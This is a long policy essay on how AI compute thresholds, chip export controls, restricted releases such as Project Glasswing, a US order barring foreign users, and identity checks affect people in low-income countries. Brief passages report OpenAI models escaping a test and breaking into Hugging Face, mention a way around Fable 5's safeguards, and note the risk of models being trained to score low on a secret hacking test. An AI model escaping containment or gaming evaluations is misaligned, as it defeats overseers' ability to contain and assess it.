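Compute thresholds rarely apply to developers in low-income countries, because a model big enough to cross the main ones costs millions of dollars to train. People in those countries could still be worse off if a rule led a company to raise prices, release models later, leave small markets or stop publishing its weights. There is little evidence so far that threshold laws have had these effects. If a poor country copies European rules for smaller AI systems, those rules may harm its own companies more than compute thresholds do.

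### What the EU and California require

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Act uses two levels of training computation. A model that took more than 10^23 operations to train normally counts as general-purpose if it can produce language, images or video. Its developer must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

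The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most capable and poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model is not among the most capable despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a capable model below it.

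The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

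California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Those companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators narrowed the bill to meet objections by raising the revenue test from $100 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits.

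SB 53, California's AI safety law, is fairly mild. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

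### Disclosure and licensing

Neither law creates a licence. A developer in California has to publish documents about a frontier model but doesn't need permission to release it. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that the state's law sets no standard a model must meet before release. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, although AEI opposes a pause.

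The EU is stricter because the Commission can restrict a model it considers dangerous, but developers don't have to wait for approval. China's security assessment for public chatbots is much closer to a licence, and it applies regardless of how much computation a model used.

California may move in that direction. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations that the state set safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and let officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. This would work much like licensing if models that failed the tests could not be sold. A separate proposed ballot measure, which the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed in January, would create a commission to regulate frontier AI companies.

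In March 2024 India's technology ministry told companies to get the government's permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to the Indian public. Start-up founders protested, a minister said that start-ups were exempt, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks after announcing it. The requirement would have affected Indian developers as well as American ones, whatever the size of their models.

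Disclosure mostly costs a company money, while licensing can also make its users wait longer for new models. In the earlier break-even example, a poor person with 40 years left lost 0.015 life-years for each year of delay. If a licence delayed every new model by six months, that person would lose 0.0075 life-years, or just under three days. The delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about 1 in 5,000. Careful inspection might reduce the risk that much, but checking only paperwork would not.

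### What it costs to cross a threshold

The cost of crossing a threshold depends on how fast the chips run and how much they cost to rent. Assume that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Then

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

That comes to about $140 million. A developer with 10,000 chips would need more than nine months.

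| Training computation | Legal effect | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU normally treats the model as general-purpose | 69,000 | $140,000 |
| 10^25 | EU presumes systemic risk | 6.9 million | $14 million |
| 10^26 | California treats the model as a frontier model | 69 million | $140 million |

The assumptions are realistic. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in about 2.8 million chip-hours, which it also priced at $2 each. The training took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations and cost about $5.6 million. These figures leave out salaries and failed experiments, so a company's real spending is higher. Supporters of SB 53, quoted in a California Legislature bill analysis, said the companies the bill covers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

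The average Malawian earns about $50 a month, so $140 million is the yearly income of more than 230,000 people. No developer in Malawi is likely to spend that much on one model, let alone earn $500 million in revenue. Almost no one in a low-income country could come close to even the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

A university or a well-funded start-up in a poor country could, however, afford the $140,000 needed to reach the lowest EU threshold. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models above that threshold, 10^23. But the EU's duties apply only to models made available in the EU. The duties at this level are also fairly light, and developers who publish a model under a genuinely open licence avoid much of the documentation. A Kenyan team that offers its model for download worldwide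 might still have to write a copyright policy and a summary of its training data for the EU.

### Firms that adapt a large model

Developers in poor countries more often adapt a model that someone else has trained than train their own. Under the EU's guidelines, someone who adapts a model takes on the duties of a model developer only if the changes take more than a third as much computation as the original training. Even then, they only have to document what they changed and the new data they used.

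Adapting an existing model ordinarily takes far less computation than that limit. Engineers estimate the number of operations in training as roughly 6 times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Suppose a team in Kampala takes an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 30 trillion tokens, and trains it further on a billion tokens of local text. The original training took about 5.4 × 10^24 operations. The adaptation takes about 1.8 × 10^20, which is 30,000 times fewer, and the computing would cost about $250 on the same assumptions as before.

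The limit could be a problem for a team that doesn't know how much computation the original model took. According to the law firm Freshfields, the limit then becomes a third of 10^25 operations if the original model poses a systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't. The lower amount of computing costs only about $46,000, but it is still nearly 200 times what the imaginary team in Kampala used.

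SB 53 is less clear on this point. Its threshold of 10^26 operations counts fine-tuning, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk. If it also counts the original developer's training, a small firm that adapts a very large open-weight model could count as a frontier developer. The firm would still avoid most of the duties, because its revenue would be far below $500 million. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered developers who adapt existing models only if they spent more than $10 million on the computing, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

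### Four cents a user

A company could pass the cost of complying with a safety law on to its users, but the cost per user is tiny. If compliance costs $20 million a year in testing, staff and lawyers, and the company has 500 million users, that comes to 4 cents per user a year. If only the 20 million subscribers covered it, each would pay an extra $1 a year on top of about $240.

For the leading companies, $20 million would be a small expense. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). At that rate, the company spends $20 million in less than five hours. A fixed cost like this also gives a company little reason to raise its prices, because the most profitable price before the law will usually still be the most profitable afterwards.

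A rule that makes every answer more expensive to produce is more likely to affect prices. For example, a company might run a second AI system to check each conversation for misuse. If the checks added 5 percent to the price, the Penda clinics in Kenya would have paid about 4.2 cents per patient for GPT-4o instead of 4 cents. The extra 0.2 cents is too little to make a clinic give up the tool.

Less competition could raise prices much more. A small company may not be able to afford a licence that OpenAI can easily pay for, and cheap rivals are especially valuable to people who can't afford a subscription. Muğurtay observes in *The Janus-Face of Innovation* (2024) that technology companies tend to charge users in developing countries the same price as everyone else for advanced features. If a licensing rule had kept DeepSeek's free chatbot out of Ethiopia, its users there would have lost far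 more than 4 cents each. SB 53's revenue test avoids this problem for most small companies.

Delay can also cost users more than compliance does. Suppose a better free model is worth 50 cents a month to a student in Lilongwe. The student loses $1.50 from a three-month delay, nearly 40 times the 4-cent cost of compliance. If the company leaves Malawi, the student loses $6 a year.

### Late launches and withdrawals

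The best-known delays to AI launches in the EU came from privacy disputes and happened before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. In May 2023 Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries and territories, including most of Africa, but not to the EU. Bard did not reach the EU until July, after the Irish data-protection regulator had raised questions about it. In September 2024, after Meta had complained about unpredictable European regulation, its licence for the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 models excluded people and companies based in the EU, while developers in Uganda could still download them.

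These cases show that companies hold back products because of regulation, but the delays were in the regulated market and mostly did not affect people in poor countries. The Commission evidently took the risk of delay seriously, because it promised that in the first year its AI Office would work with companies that signed its code of practice so they could launch models "without delay." None of this is good evidence that the AI Act's threshold has delayed a launch anywhere, and the Act's enforcement powers are only four months old.

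A company might still delay a launch everywhere while it prepares for one large market, particularly if it wants to sell the same version worldwide. This is more likely when the rule applies where the company develops its models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all based in California, so if the state required a model to pass a test before anyone could use it, users in Malawi would wait as long as users in Los Angeles.

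EU or Californian rules give a company little reason to leave Malawi, but Malawi's own rules could drive it out. The EU requires most foreign developers to appoint a representative in Europe, and companies accept this because the European market is so valuable. If Malawi required the same, some companies might leave because it has only a few thousand paying customers.

African governments could lower that risk by accepting one another's tests. If each of Africa's 54 countries required its own $1 million test, a company would spend $54 million to serve the whole continent, compared with $1 million for a single test that they all recognised. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper from the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, proposes voluntary mutual recognition of this kind.

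### Open-weight models

Having fewer open-weight models would hurt poor countries more than slightly higher prices would, because developers there already build on them. But so far, most of the models they use have been trained with too little computation to reach the thresholds. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about a third of the 10^25 floating-point operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. By the same method of estimation, the open-weight Qwen 3 models released in April 2025, the family on which Uganda's Sunflower is built, were also below that level.

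Newer models may take more than 10^25 operations to train. Above that threshold, a developer loses the EU's open-source exemptions and has to assess and reduce systemic risks. Reducing those risks is harder when the weights are open, because users can remove safeguards from a downloaded copy. A company might respond by publishing only its smaller models, or by keeping its weights private.

California's proposed shutdown requirement could have a larger effect. Under the recommendations, companies would need a way to shut down their models if necessary, but no company can shut down copies that other people have downloaded. If the final law covered those copies, it would in practice ban companies subject to it from publishing the weights of covered models. Open releases could continue if the law covered only copies under the developer's control, but the state could not then stop a dangerous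 one. Legislators' choice between these options could matter more to a developer in Kampala than everything else in the recommendations.

### Copied rules in Latin America

Some developing countries are modelling their AI laws on Europe's. Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026) summarises an International Bar Association analysis that describes this trend in Chile, Peru, Brazil and El Salvador. Peru began to apply an AI law in 2023 and updated it in 2025. Chile has been considering a bill that would sort AI systems by risk and place stricter duties on the high-risk ones. Legal experts warned that European-style requirements for risk management, documentation, testing and incident reports could strain regulators and smaller companies.

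These countries have mainly borrowed the part of the AI Act that regulates AI systems by their use, such as choosing job applicants or helping to diagnose patients, rather than by the compute used to train them. A three-person start-up can therefore have the same duties as Google. If the paperwork for a medical app costs $20,000, a Peruvian start-up with 2,000 users pays $10 per user, which is 250 times the 4 cents in the earlier example. A compute threshold of 10^25 operations would not affect that start-up.

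This is the best available evidence for Kratsios's warning that governments could hold back their own companies by copying European rules. But it is only a warning from legal experts, and Digital Watch gives no figures for companies that closed or products that were never released. Chile's bill also includes help for small businesses and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products under supervision. El Salvador's law is mainly an attempt to attract AI companies, so it is a poor example of a European-style burden. None of the four countries is low-income. Muğurtay reported in 2024 that several African countries, including Rwanda, had AI programmes but were not yet implementing regulations.

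The EU has had trouble applying its own rules for high-risk AI systems. It has postponed most of them until December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as machinery until August 2028, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. By March 2026, months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for enforcement. A government with less money and fewer specialists would probably struggle more. It could start with the uses where mistakes do the most damage, such as medical tools trained on foreign data, and leave most other small companies alone.

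### How well computation measures capability

Compute thresholds work only if dangerous models take a lot of computation to train, and that assumption is getting weaker. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier of what AI could do.

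*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, and calls it bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computation. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models, such as Fable and Mythos, may still have used more than 10^26 operations. If so, Anthropic would remain a frontier developer under SB 53, but the law would not require a report on each of its smaller models, however capable. The EU's lower threshold probably covers many of them, and the Commission can designate others.

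Falling costs will let developers in poor countries afford better models, but they also make it harder to set a threshold. Suppose developers need only a third as much computation each year to get the same result. In three years, they could match a model that takes 10^26 operations today with about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, at a cost of around $5 million. If California kept its current threshold, the law would not cover models as dangerous as today's best. If governments lowered their thresholds to keep up, the rules would start to cover public laboratories and companies in countries such as Kenya and Nigeria.

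OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing limits partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan is open to shared measures but warns that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code. Stauffacher would combine a threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 operations with evidence that a model is far more capable than earlier ones, and have a UN scientific panel review the number regularly. At today's prices, this threshold would cover only training runs that cost at least $140 million, so it would spare developers in poor countries but miss a dangerous model trained for less.

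A test based on a company's revenue or total spending has a similar weakness. It exempts a small laboratory in Nairobi from rules meant for OpenAI, but it also exempts any small laboratory that builds something dangerous. A government could deal with this by requiring small developers to test only for a few extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and by paying for the tests.

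## Limits on access by country, nationality or vetting

Governments and companies that limit access to AI mostly sort people by alliance, nationality or the importance of their employer. They seldom use income as a test, but poor countries are often among the last to get access because America's closest allies are all rich. Most low-income countries have lost little so far, either because nobody there could have afforded the restricted product or because the limits lasted only weeks. The limits matter more to countries under American arms embargoes and to anyone who has to protect locally written software.

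### Chips and the diffusion framework

The Biden administration published its AI diffusion framework in January 2025, a week before it left office. Earlier export controls on AI chips applied mainly to China and other rivals, and Chinese buyers could get round them by ordering through companies in third countries. The framework therefore covered all countries, divided into three groups.

| Group | Countries | Limit on advanced AI chips |
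|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No national cap |
| Middle group | Most of the world, including India, Switzerland, Kenya and Malawi | About 50,000 chips per country from 2025 to 2027, with exceptions |
| Embargoed group | China, Russia and about 20 others, most of them under American arms embargoes | Licences almost always refused |

The rule stated the cap in units of processing power. Each country in the middle group could receive 790 million units, and Nvidia's H100, then the standard AI chip, counted as 15,824:

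790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 chips.

A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with the United States.

No low-income country in the middle group was likely to acquire anywhere near 50,000 chips. At about $25,000 each, that many would cost $1.25 billion, roughly a tenth of everything Malawians earn in a year. With cooling and other equipment, the chips would need about 70 megawatts, more than a tenth of what all of Malawi's power stations can produce.

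Ordinary buyers would not have used up the cap anyway. A customer could order up to about 1,700 chips a year without a licence, and those chips did not count towards the country's total. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier cost estimates, 1,700 of them can perform 10^25 operations in under six months, enough to train a model that the EU presumes to carry systemic risk. A university in Lilongwe that wants to adapt an existing model to Chichewa needs a tiny fraction of that computation.

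The cap might have affected smaller countries indirectly, by limiting data centres in their bigger neighbours. In 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced plans for a data centre in Kenya that would start at 100 megawatts, enough for about 70,000 H100s. Developers in Uganda or Rwanda could have rented time on it. But the framework let large American cloud companies with special approval place up to 7 percent of their AI computing in any one capped country without counting it towards the cap, so the project might have gone ahead anyway.

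The embargoed group contained about a third of the world's low-income countries, including Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Somalia and Sudan. The small-order exemption did not apply to them, so a hospital in Kinshasa that wanted ten chips would have needed a licence and would probably not have got one. They were embargoed because of war or hostile government, not poverty, but war and poverty tend to occur in the same places. These countries had faced much the same chip restrictions since 2023, so the framework did not make their position much worse.

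National caps had a use even in countries that could hardly buy any chips. If Malawi had been exempt while India had a cap, smugglers could have registered a company in Malawi and ordered chips for customers in China. The small-order exemption had the same weakness on a smaller scale, since ten shell companies could buy 17,000 chips between them. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, listed ending low-volume exemptions among the options for a replacement rule. That change would have affected universities in poor countries far more than the national caps would have.

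The framework also required developers to get a licence before sending the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to data centres in most countries outside the allied group. Open-weight models were exempt. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the rule covered weights and not the models themselves. Someone who types a question into a chatbot never receives its weights, so the nurse in the imaginary Malawian clinic could have kept using the chatbot.

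According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Trump administration announced the framework's repeal in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, and said the framework "stifled American innovation." The older 2023 controls remained in place. They required a licence for advanced chips going to more than forty countries, most of them in the Middle East, in Central Asia or under arms embargoes. A buyer in Malawi or Mozambique did not ordinarily need one.

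In January 2026 the government eased its limits by agreeing to consider sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China case by case, but in November it introduced licence requirements for five more countries. A Chinese cloud company may therefore now have a better chance of buying good chips than a hospital in Kinshasa, which is hard to justify on security grounds alone.

### Project Glasswing

A restricted release limits access by organisation instead of by country. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to be made generally available. It gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project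 Glasswing* (2026).

Business Today (2026) reported from India that the first partners included technology companies, financial institutions and American government agencies. British banks followed soon after. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (16 April 2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and northern Europe described intense interest from British chief executives.

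On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. The South Korean newspaper Financial News (2026), citing the Financial Times, named 14 of the countries: Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and eight in western Europe. The World Bank classes all of these except India as high-income. None of the 14 is in Africa or Latin America, although the list was incomplete.

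The best explanation for the choice is probably Anthropic's own test, which was how much damage an attack on the organisation's software could do. The company estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Alliance with the United States doesn't fully explain the choice, since neither India nor Switzerland has a defence treaty with it, and both had been in the diffusion framework's middle group. Income doesn't explain it either, since several rich Gulf countries were missing from the list.

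That is a sensible test for rationing a dangerous tool, but few organisations in small countries could pass it. Malawi has about 22 million people. Even if criminals shut down its whole electricity grid, the number of people who lost power would be less than a quarter of Anthropic's estimate. India has banks and phone companies with hundreds of millions of customers, which may be why it was on the list and Malawi was not. Applicants also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which would be difficult for a hospital with no security staff.

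The same test brings some benefit to people in countries that were left out. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft were among the roughly 200 firms with access by June. Phones, routers and office computers in Malawi run software from these companies. Anthropic also chose many of the new partners because other organisations, including governments, rely on their code. When one of these companies fixes a flaw, it can send the fix to all its customers.

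Wealth did not guarantee access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the EU's institutions negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered them Mythos in early June, and that they lost it days later because of the American order. At the start of July the European Commission was still seeking access through Glasswing. It did have GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model, its spokesman told reporters, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

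Europe can also press for access in ways that a poor country can't. Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency* said the EU's AI Act would soon let officials demand access to the riskiest models and fine companies that refuse, though it doubted that they would always comply.

### The cost of being left out

An organisation without Mythos can suffer because nobody finds the flaws in its own software, or because attackers learn from the repairs that other people publish. Attackers can compare a program before and after an update, work out what was wrong, and attack computers that still run the old version.

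AI makes it much faster to write attacks on publicly known flaws. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos wrote a working attack on an already public Windows flaw in 31 minutes. Suppose that a hospital in London installs each update after 7 days and a clinic in Malawi after 90. If attackers need a week to write an attack, the clinic is exposed for 83 days and the hospital is not exposed at all. If they need only half an hour, the hospital is exposed for 7 days and the clinic for 90.

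Faster attacks therefore add about a week for both. The number of updates matters more. If companies with Mythos publish 100 repairs a year instead of 10, the clinic's exposure rises from 830 days to 9,000, counting each day that each flaw stays open, and the hospital's rises from none to 700. Both were vulnerable to these flaws before, but ordinary criminals didn't know about most of them. So a programme that finds flaws for everyone can temporarily harm the people who are slowest to install the repairs.

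Giving the clinic access to Mythos would not get its updates installed any sooner. Anthropic similarly says that the bottleneck for the software industry as a whole is now checking, disclosing and repairing flaws, not finding them.

Access to a strong model matters more for software that only one country uses. Microsoft will not look for mistakes in a passport system that a contractor wrote for Malawi's immigration department, which suffered the 2024 attack described earlier. A model that is good at finding them would help a government that can't afford many security engineers. Those excluded from Mythos could still buy a tool from Anthropic that searched code with its public models. It could probably find simple mistakes, but not the subtle ones that made Mythos famous.

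The security case for starting with a small group is nevertheless strong. In June Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had good enough safeguards to make these abilities available to everyone. If it had released Mythos to the public without them in April, criminals could also have used it against Malawi's passport office, and Malawi's government would have been among the least prepared. The programme gave defenders some time, which was useful only if they released fixes.

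That time was short, because Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Tech Brew reported in the spring that hackers were already using comparable AI to break into widely used software. Each month that a country's defenders waited for access therefore used up a good part of the head start. Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools, compared with about 200 that had them.

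In August the company widened access by making Mythos 5, the successor model, available through its code-checking product, and it started a $35 million fund to secure open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The fund may be worth more to poor countries than a few extra places in the programme, because governments and companies there can use open-source software and get fixes to it for free.

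### The order against foreign nationals

The American order of 12 June 2026 restricted access explicitly by nationality. Three days earlier, Anthropic had launched two versions of one model: Fable 5 for the public, and Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, for Glasswing partners. The Commerce Department then learned of a way to get around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before letting any foreign person use either version.

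According to Mayer Brown, the letter gave two legal grounds. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep American goods from military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither ground obviously supports a ban on everyone else, but the letter applied the same ban to a surgeon in London or a nurse in Malawi as to a Russian intelligence officer.

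The order did not bar all noncitizens. As the Harvard Law Review essay explains, the regulations do not treat lawful residents of the United States as foreign. A Malawian living in Ohio with a green card could have used Fable 5, but a Malawian visiting Ohio or living in Blantyre could not. The order also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

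Lawyers doubt that using a chatbot from abroad counts as an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, but the model stays in the company's data centre. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought existing law did not cover it.

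The government could reply that a foreign company can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation, so access might gradually give away some of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is unconvincing, because the regulations let foreigners in the United States receive ordinary finished software even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it, and distillation takes at least as much work. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

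The legal dispute over whether remote access is an export matters to poor countries. If it is, the US government can cut a country off from an American chatbot with a private letter to one company. If it isn't, the government can restrict chips and weights, which few people in Malawi would ever buy, but not the services they use.

### Why everyone lost access

Tech Policy Press reported that Anthropic shut out all its customers because it could not reliably tell which of them were foreign. An internet address shows roughly where a computer is, but not who is using it, and a home address and an American credit card don't prove citizenship. The company received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and had no practical way to check the citizenship of its hundreds of millions of users that evening.

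The ban harmed American customers so much that it was difficult to sustain, which accidentally gave people in poor countries some protection. If Anthropic had been able to cut off only foreign users, the government would have faced less pressure at home to lift the ban, and it might have lasted much longer.

Amazon's chief executive had reportedly raised concerns with the White House before the order, but Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global. Mayer Brown, although sceptical about the law, accepts that the models' reported ability to attack computers gave officials factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services. Officials who had just learned of a weakness might reasonably have wanted to restrict access before investigating it.

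The choice of who to exclude is much harder to defend. A criminal in Ohio could have exploited the same weakness, and an American accomplice could have helped a foreign spy. If officials thought Fable 5 was dangerous, briefly suspending it for everybody would have been more logical. If they were mainly worried about China and Russia, they could have named those countries.

The ban also harmed security. Chatham House notes that it covered foreign safety institutes and cyber defenders in allied countries, whose tests and warnings the United States uses. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), a cybersecurity researcher recalled that American attempts to restrict exports of encryption software in the 1990s had generally failed. But a model that stays on Anthropic's computers is easier to withhold than encryption software, which could be copied.

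A clinic in a low-income country probably lost little. Fable 5 had been public for three days before the order, which lasted eighteen days, and Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous public model, remained available. Wingrove and Metz report that Fable 5 already passed certain questions about biology and cybersecurity to Opus 4.8 as a precaution, so some of the nurse's harder questions about infections might have gone to the older model anyway. The order would have disrupted a clinic that had built its daily work around Fable 5, but hardly any clinic could have done that in three days.

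### The staged return

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The permission also covered those organisations' foreign employees. Access now depended on employer rather than nationality, so a Malawian engineer at an approved American power company could use the model, but Malawi's own power company could not.

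On 30 June the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department said it could bring the restrictions back. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but usage was held to half the normal weekly limits for the first week, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

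The threat of another ban may now do more harm than June's ban did. A health ministry choosing a model for its clinics has to consider whether the US government might cut off access to it. Greenberg Traurig warns that the duty to block foreigners could extend to any app or automated system that sends requests to a restricted model. In that case, a charity that built a maternal-health service on Fable would have to remove the model. The cautious choice is to build on an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw, or to design the service so that it can change models quickly, as Penda did in Kenya.

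### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners

OpenAI's experience that month shows how a government can limit access without an export order. The company was due to launch GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of "trusted partners" whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" on social media. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

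Ordinary Americans had to wait for GPT-5.6 along with everyone else. Using the figures in the earlier break-even example, a poor person loses about four hours of life from a twelve-day delay. This overstates the loss, because older models remained available. Checking for a serious weakness could easily justify a loss of that size.

An executive order of 2 June set the framework for such requests. Under it, the government asks developers to let it examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Officials use a classified test to measure how well a model can attack computers. The order says it creates no licence, but the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the system licensing in all but name, because companies had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

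The American government now also has a say in choosing partners. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, July 2026) cited a CNBC report that the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent, now needed government approval. The White House described participation as voluntary. A hospital group in Ghana that wants early access may now have to persuade the American government as well as the company.

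Nobody outside the process knows what would persuade the administration to grant access. It finished a detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. As of October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) found no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It recommended that a federal standards agency publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Such criteria would suit poor countries fairly well if the agency applied them abroad, because a water company in Lilongwe does the same job as one in Denver.

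It is unclear whether foreign governments can take part. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as an unknown whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with them. American companies are confused too. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America." A government that can hire Washington lawyers has a better chance of finding out how to join.

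Officials have good reasons to keep parts of this secret. If they published the test they use to measure hacking ability, developers could train models to score low on it, and hostile states would learn what the government fears most. Neither reason justifies secrecy about who may apply. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that decisions about access are moving out of open politics and into security policy, where outsiders find it harder to object.

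Secret criteria also leave room for bargaining. According to Axios, the US administration judges partners by how much they help the United States win the AI race, including through data centres and supplies of critical minerals. The United Arab Emirates can offer money and electricity. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, might have something to trade despite its poverty and the arms embargo. Most low-income countries have much less to offer, and bargaining is the most direct way that limits based on alliance could become limits based on wealth.

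By late 2026 the public could again use Anthropic's strongest general model. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November with safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, alongside Mythos 5.2, which lacks them. Organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2 (*Claude Mythos 5.2*, from the software directory TrustList, 2026), and Anthropic offers it to vetted users in security and the life sciences (*Claude Mythos 5.2*, from Anthropic). Vetting now makes almost no difference to a nurse or a teacher, but it could matter a good deal to a laboratory in Uganda that studies dangerous viruses, because the public version may refuse or redirect some of its questions.

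### Identity checks

A company that wants to keep out dangerous users without banning whole countries has to find out who its users are. It can ask for an identity document, check the organisation they work for, or look at what they plan to do. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations that wanted certain advanced models through its developer service to show a government-issued identity document from a country it supports. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies that are more than half owned by firms from places such as China, wherever those companies operate.

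Such checks are fairer than a ban on foreigners, because an honest person can pass them. They also protect poor countries from criminals who would otherwise open a new account each time a company closed the old one. But a determined criminal can borrow or buy somebody else's papers, and honest people without papers cannot get access.

World Bank figures from 2018 suggest that about 45 percent of women and 30 percent of men in low-income countries had no national identity card or similar document. An identity check on every chatbot user would therefore exclude more women than men. It would probably affect few current users, who tend to be educated people in cities. But if a voice service later reached every adult, the same check would shut out more than a third of them.

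Poor people may still have identity documents. Malawi registered about 9 million people for national identity cards in a single campaign in 2017, so the imaginary nurse almost certainly has one. Most African countries also require identification to buy a SIM card, which means many phone users have already passed some kind of check. A company could accept a registered phone number for low-risk uses. But the nurse's card helps only if the company's software can read it, and a company with a few thousand Malawian customers may never add support for it.

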